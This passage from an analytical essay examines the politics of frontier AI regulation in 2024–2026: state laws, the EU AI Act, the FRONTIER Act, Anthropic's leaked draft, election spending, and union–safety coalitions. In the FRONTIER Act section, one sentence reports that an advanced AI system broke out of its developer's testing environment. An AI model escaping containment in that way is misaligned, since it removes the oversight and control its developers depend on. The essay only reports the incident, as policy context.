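| What sponsors gave up | State regulator, lawsuits before any harm | Outside audits | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, fines of up to $30 million |
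| Result | Vetoed in 2024 | Signed in 2025 | Signed in 2025 |

Under SB 1047, a company that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have owed $100 million for a first violation that caused harm. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in every 53 minutes. Neither law that passed stops a developer from releasing a model it knows is dangerous.

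Most of the leading companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so the two states largely turned that promise into a legal duty. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed would have expected this. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers added more, because they give officials information that a company might prefer to withhold.

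No disaster prompted either law. The sponsors had to create the interest themselves, and both used the subject to run for Congress in 2026.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha in Brussels

In the European Union, governments argued on the developers' behalf. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on everyone who built a "foundation model", a general-purpose model that other products can build on. Two European start-ups objected: Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, held shares in Mistral and advised it.

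In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose AI models, initially without penalties, in place of binding rules. The proposal nearly ended negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The final compromise, in December, required all developers of these models to document their work and respect copyright, with some exemptions for open models. Only developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which was more than the French company Mistral had used for any of its models at the time.

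Mistral and Aleph Alpha had few employees and little money compared with the American companies, so the usual sources of political power don't explain their influence. But they had a persuasive public purpose, since European governments feared depending on American technology. Trumbull would expect such a purpose to matter more than money. Two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in it, and some members of the Parliament felt misled. The developers did not get everything they wanted, because the rules for the most capable models remained binding. Both start-ups later signed the code of practice that explains how to comply.

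### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. It grew out of a much longer draft they had published in June. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours. Policy Gradients, a publication of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, attributes much of the criticism to the draft's treatment of state laws.

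A company's duties under the bill grow with its size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must let a licensed outside evaluator assess its safety continuously. Fines run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long breach could cost 30 times the largest fine under SB 53.

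The evaluator must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is one in 100, the expected harm is $100 billion and it fails. Evaluators would be guessing at both the chance and the benefits, so a lenient one could justify almost any answer.

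The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also let the Commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the secretary would need a fresh finding to renew it. The order would also cover new versions of the model, and anyone who deliberately violated the order could go to prison for up to ten years. Developers would get some protection in return, because no other official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds by any other means.

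The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing and spending but never lower them. If cheaper training methods let a small company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the department could not lower the threshold to cover it without a new law.

Recent events helped the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin points out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* suggests that Congress was also partly responding to Illinois, whose legislature had just passed SB 315, a frontier law with mandatory outside audits. Wiener had dropped audits from SB 53 to get it passed, but within a year both a state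 bill and a federal one included them.

By early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on a different AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

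### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same numbers. Hashim's comparison in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) shows that the two bills differ mostly in who decides.

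| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence and must show independence from the industry | Register with the Commerce Department, with no licence or minimum standards |
| Blocking a dangerous model | The Commerce secretary issues an order, and a court can review the final version | The department must persuade a federal court, which owes its judgement no deference |
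| Updating the rules | The department reviews minimum requirements every year | Congress must pass another law |
| State frontier laws | Overridden | Overridden, and states also couldn't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on AI systems that do AI research. The draft would also have required companies to undergo outside evaluation, which federal law does not. But it would have overridden the state laws and fixed the federal rules in place, leaving the public with little protection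 if the risks grew.

Anthropic had a reason to fear officials with wide discretion. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and a federal appeals court had upheld that decision in September. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

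*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic, long seen as the safety-minded developer, as on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, admitted that the bill's wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He added that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because its ideas about slowing AI down were too new to put into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

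### Calls for a slowdown

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

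*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation much tougher than the leaked draft. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

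A company can have a selfish reason to want a law that slows it down. Suppose each of five developers would lose $5 billion by falling six months behind the others. Suppose also that a six-month delay by all five would make a disaster less likely, and that this would be worth $3 billion to each of them. A company that waited alone would lose $5 billion and get perhaps a fifth of the safety benefit, worth $0.6 billion. If a law made all five wait, each would get the full $3 billion benefit and none would fall behind the others. This example leaves out the revenue that a delay would postpone and the Chinese developers that an American law wouldn't bind, but the companies still face Olson's free-rider problem.

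An agreed pause could also raise AI companies' profits by easing price competition and cutting training costs, just as holding back output would raise profits for Olson's competing firms. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on roughly this theory. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treat the company leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one.

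AI companies that ask Congress for a slowdown are probably safe from antitrust liability because of a 1961 Supreme Court ruling. In the 1950s, a group of eastern railroads paid for a publicity campaign that helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The truckers sued, and the Court ruled in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* that antitrust law does not forbid competitors to campaign together for legislation, even out of self-interest. That protection would not cover companies that privately agreed to delay their models, so it is legally safer for AI companies to lobby for a binding rule than to arrange a pause themselves.

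Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates, fought over AI policy in the midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, wants stronger safeguards.

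Groups that favoured regulation outspent the industry's groups by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage. The first figure includes some groups that are more concerned about companies' power than about disasters. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses another tracker and gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats. These figures cover only spending for or against particular federal candidates, so they are well below the $180 million in donations that Campaign Legal Center reported.

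The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary in New York City. By Stan's account, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total at $21.3 million, about 42% of the two networks' primary spending. The industry's money may have helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted to regulate the industry.

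After that, the industry's network became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts two more competitive races that the network entered and lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

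Most of the Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans lost. Two other groups campaigned against 11 candidates they linked to the AI industry or to weak rules on it, and all 11 lost. These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and most of the 11 were Republicans. The cryptocurrency industry's win count was similarly misleading. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the industry's main super PAC boasted of winning 86 of 93 races but had won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

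It is also unclear how much AI influenced voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' win partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. The poll combined AI with data centres, so many of the 56% may have been thinking of their electricity bills. An issue can also be important to voters without changing whom they support.

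Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party can't wait until the 2028 election to act. Hashim expects Congress to pass something stricter than the FRONTIER Act within months, perhaps with mandatory testing and official approval for the most powerful models. That looks optimistic, because Senate Democrats would still need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump would have to sign the bill. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) also point out that the Democrats who won are a varied group who agree on little about what to do.

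### Who pays for the safety groups

Like the citizen groups in Walker's survey, the AI safety groups on the public's side of this fight have depended on a few rich patrons rather than small donations. The largest over the past decade has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was an early funder of the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. The Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, is another important donor.

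Several of these patrons also have ties to Anthropic, which the laws would regulate. Tallinn led the company's first big investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. By Gage's count, Anthropic has given $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First. Sledge notes that the company barred the non-profit from spending this money on elections. But if the group uses Anthropic's money for its lobbying, it can spend more of its other donations on candidates.

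Patrons can solve the free-rider problem for people who could never organise, including future generations. But future people can't complain if a patron misjudges what they would want. A donor who worries about human extinction may fund work to prevent biological weapons attacks and neglect fraud or biased hiring software, which do more harm today. And a group that depends on an AI company may hesitate to ask for something that would ruin the company, such as a permanent ban on training larger models.

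Anthropic's money has not silenced the safety movement, since its advocates attacked the leaked draft within a day or two. It is harder to measure how much criticism grant recipients chose not to make. It would help if safety groups published the share of their income that comes from AI companies and those companies' investors. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require evaluators to disclose their funding to the government.

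### Why companies ask for rules on themselves

Under Wilson's scheme, we would expect AI developers to oppose regulation together, and in 2024 most of them did. By 2026 the leaders of four of the largest had endorsed a slowdown. They may be sincerely worried, want to burden their rivals, or hope that a mild law will prevent a strict one.

There is little evidence that the AI companies supporting these laws are trying to burden smaller rivals. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all put their heaviest duties on the biggest companies. A start-up that had spent $900 million on AI would be exempt from the federal bill's audits. Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to the strongest models, so it might help weaker companies catch up. It is more plausible that the supporters are trying to burden their large rivals. A company that sells access to its models can withdraw a dangerous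 one, but Meta and others have published models that anyone can copy, so they could never fully comply with an order to suspend one.

Some AI developers have tried to head off stricter laws. In 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's. Anthropic's draft would have replaced three state laws with a federal one that regulators could not strengthen. Neither proposal proves bad faith, since a company can reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty. But a developer that mainly wanted more safety would have had no reason to leave standards for evaluators out of its draft.

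A company's stated views are most credible when it gives something up to act on them. Anthropic delayed its own training without a legal duty to do so, and its $40 million went to people who want to regulate it. But the delay was short, and a reputation for safety helps Anthropic sell models to cautious businesses. The November plan is stronger evidence of sincerity than the leaked draft, but Amodei published it after an election that had already made a tough law more likely. The plan might reflect Anthropic's real preferences or an attempt to stay influential with the new majority.

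I don't expect one motive to explain every company or everyone who works there. Many of the employees who signed the July letter hold shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so they had less to gain from one than their employers' lobbyists had from a mild law.

### Which predictions held

Wilson's scheme fit events well until about the end of 2025. SB 1047 failed, the laws that followed depended heavily on their sponsors, and developers or their allies got the most demanding parts removed in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels. Congress has still passed no frontier AI law.

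The scheme has fit events less well since then. Three state legislatures passed frontier AI laws in about a year, so such laws are not rare for a subject this new. Concern about AI grew during a summer of reported incidents, and Culpepper would expect companies to lose influence when an issue gets that much attention. The industry also split, and the side that claimed to speak for the public had more money to spend. Callander describes a race between regulators and a growing industry in which the industry gains the political advantage over time, but the later proposals were stronger than the earlier ones.

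Companies' lobbying in the next Congress should show why they support a federal AI law. Most of the companies that support one also want it to override state laws. If Democrats removed the override and Anthropic and OpenAI still supported the bill, fear of stricter state rules could not be their main reason. If they withdrew their support, it probably was. Lobbying over the thresholds would be just as informative, because a company that wanted to burden small rivals would ask Congress to let the Commerce Department lower them.

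Without waiting for Congress, researchers could compare what companies say in public with what they ask for in private. They could use state public-records laws to request developers' letters to governors and legislators about SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, then list every change each company sought and whether it made the duties heavier or lighter. If the subscribers' antitrust suit survives the companies' first motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs could also demand internal emails about the slowdown, which would be better evidence of motive than chief executives' essays.

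## Whether unions and AI safety groups can act together

AI safety groups have expert staff and a few rich donors, but hardly any members. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that the largest AI safety protest in American history drew about 200 people in San Francisco in March 2026. Unions have millions of members and already employ lobbyists. Some safety advocates therefore hope unions will help them pass laws on frontier AI.

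Unions have a weak reason to act with AI safety groups, since preventing an AI disaster helps union members no more than anyone else, while a rule on automation may save members' jobs. Unions might still support a safety law, because they have campaigned for broad benefits before, as they did for Medicare. It is less clear whether they would give up anything of their own to get one.

### When a union would leave

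Suppose a union values a job rule at 10 and a safety law at 2, and has joined a coalition that wants both in one package. Legislators then offer it a guaranteed job rule without the safety law. Accepting gets the union 10, while staying in the coalition gets it 12 if the package passes and nothing if it fails. The union should stay only if the package has more than about an 83% chance of passing, and few bills have such good odds. If the safety law also had a 25% chance of passing without the union's help, leaving would be worth 10.5, and the package would need more than an 87.5% chance.

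Legislators can seldom guarantee an outcome. If the job rule alone had only a 50% chance of passing, the union should stay in the coalition as long as the package had more than about a 42% chance. A union that expects to lose on its own is therefore a more reliable partner than one that is close to winning.

A safety group faces the same temptation. If it values the safety law at 10 and the job rule at 1, it should accept an offer of the safety law alone unless the package of both has more than a 91% chance of passing. But AI developers have more reason to want the union to leave the coalition than to want the safety group to leave, since a job rule that binds hospitals or trucking companies costs them much less than a safety law.

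The example leaves out reputation. A union that abandons its allies can't count on their help later, so partners who expect to need each other again may turn down a good offer.

### Leicht's dilemma

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* in early 2025 that he expected job losses to crowd out other AI issues, because voters notice unemployment and politicians already have policies to offer against it. Many of those policies would limit the use of AI without making the models safer.

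He thought safety advocates could gain popular support by allying with threatened workers, an alliance that would suit those who want slower development. But it would also make them look hostile to technology, and they would lose access to officials such as David Sacks, who then led the White House's work on AI. If they sided with the technology industry instead, a public backlash against AI could defeat their proposals along with the industry's. Staying neutral would avoid both risks, but a slowdown is expensive, and politicians are unlikely to accept the expense unless some organised group demands it.

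By September 2025 Leicht opposed building a mass movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argued that useful safety policies change too quickly for a popular campaign to follow. A movement formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would already have had an obsolete demand. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody can see whether deaths are falling, but nobody can count the AI disasters that a law prevented. He also expected people who had joined because of jobs or the environment to take over the movement, since their goals are easier to see and explain.

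Leicht also worried that politicians, who treat spontaneous anger as a sign of what many other voters think, might discount it if they learned that safety donors had paid to organise it. He preferred narrow groups that represent a real constituency, and suggested they work on labour and artists' copyright. His example was Encode, which combines youth advocacy with bills against AI-made images of child abuse. He was objecting to a merged movement, so a safety group could follow his advice and still work with a union on a particular bill.

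### Starting from everyday worries

Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for ordinary people) presents the opposite case. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will eventually pass something on AI, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what it contains. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction from AI, thinks campaigners should begin with children, jobs and data centres, and use these "side roads", as he calls them, to lead people to the subject of extinction.

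A 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation found that extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, which weakens the worry that other causes would push it off the agenda. Sherman and McCoy also think the causes share a root, because job losses and runaway AI both involve a few companies making decisions that nobody else can check. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise treats concentrated power as common ground and urges advocates to visit unions and churches.

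The poll supports Leicht as much as it supports his critics. If most people rank extinction last, they will drop that issue first when a legislator offers them something else, as the union does in the example. Advocates of a broad movement cannot yet point to a safety law that it got passed.

Leicht added a more specific objection in a 2026 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. If unemployment reached 10%, he expected voters to demand that companies stop using AI in workplaces, and to care much less whether developers kept building it. Developers could then keep their strongest models private and use them to build stronger ones. An accountant whose job was safe might accept this, but many safety researchers fear it more than public release, because outsiders would know less about what the models could do. Unions and safety groups that jointly demanded a "pause" could therefore disagree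 over whether the law should restrict the use of AI or its development.

Leicht may distinguish too sharply between the use and development of AI. Developers pay for training partly with revenue from customers and partly with money from investors who expect that revenue to grow. Strict limits on use would reduce both, which would probably slow development. But a rule covering one profession would hardly affect a developer's total revenue.

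### How the 2025 moratorium failed

The strongest evidence that unions and AI safety groups can act together is their campaign against preemption of state AI law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The AFL-CIO and 32 national labour organisations called on senators to remove the provision. In a joint letter, the AFL-CIO (2025), Actors' Equity and other unions warned that it would block state action on worker surveillance and automated firing. AI safety groups, children's advocates, musicians, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed it.

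At the end of June, Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz offered a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted some state laws on children's safety and performers' likenesses. On 30 June the AFL-CIO (2025) rejected it as "dangerously worse than the original version" and asked senators to vote to delete the ban. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

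The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed the ban. Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it once he had lost, and so did others who had been willing to accept it. Unions also weren't the main reason the ban failed. Leicht mainly credits popular opposition on the right, which reached senators through Blackburn and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. That is plausible, since Republicans controlled the Senate and few of them relied on the AFL-CIO's support.

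The AFL-CIO's refusal is better evidence about the coalition, because the federation opposed the compromise on behalf of all its members even though performers would have got part of what they wanted. However, the compromise offered most other workers nothing, so the refusal doesn't show whether unions would abandon their allies for a good deal.

### Preemption attempts since then

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts continued efforts by supporters of preemption. None of their attempts had become a statute by the end of November 2026.

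| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Add preemption to the annual defence bill | Congress left it out in December |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states over AI laws, and cutting off some broadband money | In effect, but state laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them |
| 20 March 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Needs Congress to act |
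| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act, with a three-year ban on state rules for AI development | A narrower bill followed |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI rules | Put out for public comment |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, overriding state rules in three areas | In committee |
| 19 November 2026 | Revised plan from Representative Lori Trahan that would keep stronger state laws | For the next Congress |

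The defence bill followed the same pattern as the moratorium. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported the attempt on 19 November, and the next day the AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to the House to object on behalf of its 64 unions. State legislators and attorneys general also objected, and the final text, released on 7 December, contained no preemption.

Unions and safety groups can win in Congress and still lose a state law. The executive order had some effect even without a new statute. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has opposed every federal attempt, complained that the change removed "many important safety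 and testing requirements". The lawsuits were not the only cause, because Polis had wanted to soften the law since he signed it.

The June 2026 draft again put unions and AI safety groups on the same side. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions, Randi Weingarten and Sara Nelson, responded "Hard no". Industry groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

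More than 130 organisations and officials signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), including unions of teachers, public employees, communications workers and screenwriters, and a safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI. The draft act would have let states regulate how companies deploy AI but not how they develop it. The signatories argued that the only way to stop a model from helping with a bioweapon is to train it not to, so a company could describe almost any rule on a model's behaviour as a rule on development. A state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case rather than spend years litigating the point.

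The draft was so broad that both unions and AI safety groups stood to lose laws. The letter lists the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which DLA Piper also thought the draft could override. It also lists laws on digital replicas in Tennessee, California and Arkansas, and safety rules for self-driving vehicles in four states.

### A narrower bill could split them

The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on AI developers only where they concern risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would keep general state laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for children. The Act would override the frontier laws that safety groups fought for, but would probably leave in place most of the state laws that unions care about, such as those on hiring software.

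A federal preemption bill that spared state job laws could remove most of the unions' reason to fight. Suppose a union values its state's job laws at 10 and the state's frontier law at 2, and a campaign that costs it 1 would lower the chance of preemption by 25 percentage points. If the bill threatened both, the campaign would be worth 25% of 12, or 3, so the union should run it. But if the bill threatened only the frontier law, the campaign would be worth 0.5, which is less than it costs.

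The safety groups have more at stake in this version. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the override would start at once and never expire, although the system of outside evaluators meant to replace the state laws would take years to set up. It also feared that loose drafting would extend the override to laws protecting patients and consumers. That would give more groups a reason to keep opposing the override, so sponsors who wanted to divide them would need to draft the clause carefully.

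Trahan's November plan calls for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. This is close to what the unions have asked for, and it would remove most of the conflict if Congress passed it. But someone would have to decide which law protects people better. That would be hard if, for example, the federal law required outside audits, which New York's does not, but allowed more than New York's 72 hours for reporting incidents.

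### Endorsements and declarations

In 2024 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, endorsed SB 1047. Leicht notes that the bill's supporters had sought the union's help. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill 12 days after signing the union's own bill on digital replicas. The endorsement shows that a union can support a law that offers its members no special benefit. But the two bills were separate, so the union did not have to risk its own bill to support SB 1047.

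Safety groups have also supported the unions. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces a letter to Congress that Encode and ARI signed alongside the AFL-CIO and the unions of teachers, service employees and food workers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. The signatories call for strong labour protections and a federal law that acts as "a floor, not a ceiling". AI security appears only in the letter's polling figures. The safety groups were supporting a labour programme, perhaps hoping for similar help later.

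The Future of Life Institute invited people from across the political range, which it called "Bernie-to-Bannon", to a two-day conference in New Orleans. The conference produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026, whose signatories include unions, religious leaders and conservatives. The declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

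Catherine Bracy, who attended, runs TechEquity, a Californian group that leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights and consumer organisations. In *The Critics are Right*, she recalls that she had never met 97% of the people in the room and was surprised by how much they agreed. She admits that the declaration isn't coherent enough to serve as a political statement. Signing it doesn't commit anyone to lobby, spend money or refuse a separate deal. The meeting may still matter, because people who have met can call each other when a bill comes up.

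Relations are often worse than the declaration suggests. Bracy complains that AI safety groups have more money than the left and seem to criticise the left most harshly. In a 2026 Democratic primary in North Carolina, a super PAC led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Senator Sanders. The labour journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of human extinction alienated some people on the labour left, who think AI companies exaggerate what their products can do.

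### Unions with different interests

AI threatens the members of some unions but gives work to others, especially the building trades that construct data centres. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports that leaders at the AFL-CIO's convention in June 2026 made clear they didn't support the moratorium on new data centres that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want. Chrissy Lynch, head of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, argued that hospitals and universities needed the centres too.

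The convention easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between "Big Tech" and working people. A federation of 65 unions can agree on a general statement like that, or on human review of automated decisions, which eliminates no member's job. It would have more trouble endorsing a limit on computing power, which some safety advocates consider the most practical way to slow AI down. No building-trades union is named on either the Economic Policy Institute's letter or Demand Progress's.

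The Teamsters, who don't belong to the AFL-CIO, are also missing from both letters. They need allies less because politicians in both parties are competing for their support. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* reports that at the union's convention in June 2026, Hawley endorsed a federal ban on self-driving trucks replacing commercial drivers and called for workers to have rights over AI in the workplace. Two Democrats, Senator Cory Booker and Representative Ro Khanna, also spoke. All three are possible candidates for president in 2028.

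Hawley has backed the Teamsters and has also pushed, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, for a vote on a bill about advanced AI. But his support gives the Teamsters a better chance of getting what they want separately, and in the example that makes a union more likely to leave. Unions didn't need AI safety groups earlier that month, when the House passed a bill to speed up first union contracts after 20 Republicans defied their party (CBS News, *House passes pro-union bill after 20 Republicans defy party*, 2026).

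### Neighbours of data centres

Opponents of data centres have stopped more AI investment than unions or safety groups have. The news site Heatmap, whose figures Understanding AI quotes, counted more than 25 projects, together worth over $50 billion, that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. Developers cancelled 40% of the projects that met local opposition. By spring 2026, legislators in 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new data centres.

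In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a billion-dollar data centre reportedly meant for Meta. The commission's meetings usually drew about three people. More than 100 people spoke, nearly two-thirds of them about water, and the meeting ended after two in the morning. In November the township banned new data centres for six months, and the developer later withdrew.

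These campaigns don't have much of a free-rider problem, because each household near the site has a lot to lose and neighbours can easily see who turned up. But being local also limits what they can do for AI safety. A cancelled site slows AI development only if the company can't find another one soon enough, and after a developer withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar project about 100 miles north. The $50 billion is also small compared with the roughly $400 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta spent on capital investment in 2025 alone, and developers would have spread it over several years.

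Local opponents and safety advocates also disagree about the facts. Water use was the most common reason for opposition in press reports, but data centres use little water compared with factories or farms. A safety group that repeated the complaint about water would risk the reputation for expertise that Leicht thinks it most needs to keep. The complaint about higher electricity bills is better founded, because utilities sometimes pass the cost of new power lines on to all their customers.

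Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have proposed connecting the two causes through a bill that would ban new data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. This would give neighbours a delay and safety advocates something to bargain with. One forecaster put the bill's chance of passing in the Republican Congress at "less than zero". Building trades unions would still oppose it in a Democratic Congress.

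### What each partner would trade away

Each group is likely to trade away what it values least. Unions would probably let Congress override state laws on frontier AI if their own state laws survived. A building-trades union could settle for a promise of union labour on every site, and Howell's residents could settle for having the data centre built elsewhere. Leicht thinks companies could buy off much of the purely local resistance by paying the towns.

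Safety groups would have to decide whether rules requiring a human driver in the vehicle and limits on AI therapy were worth delaying a federal law on AI testing. Many of their supporters would probably think not, since they expect great benefits from AI once it is safe. Some might welcome cheaper freight and medical advice. Safety groups could give up those rules with little regret, and unions have good reason to suspect this.

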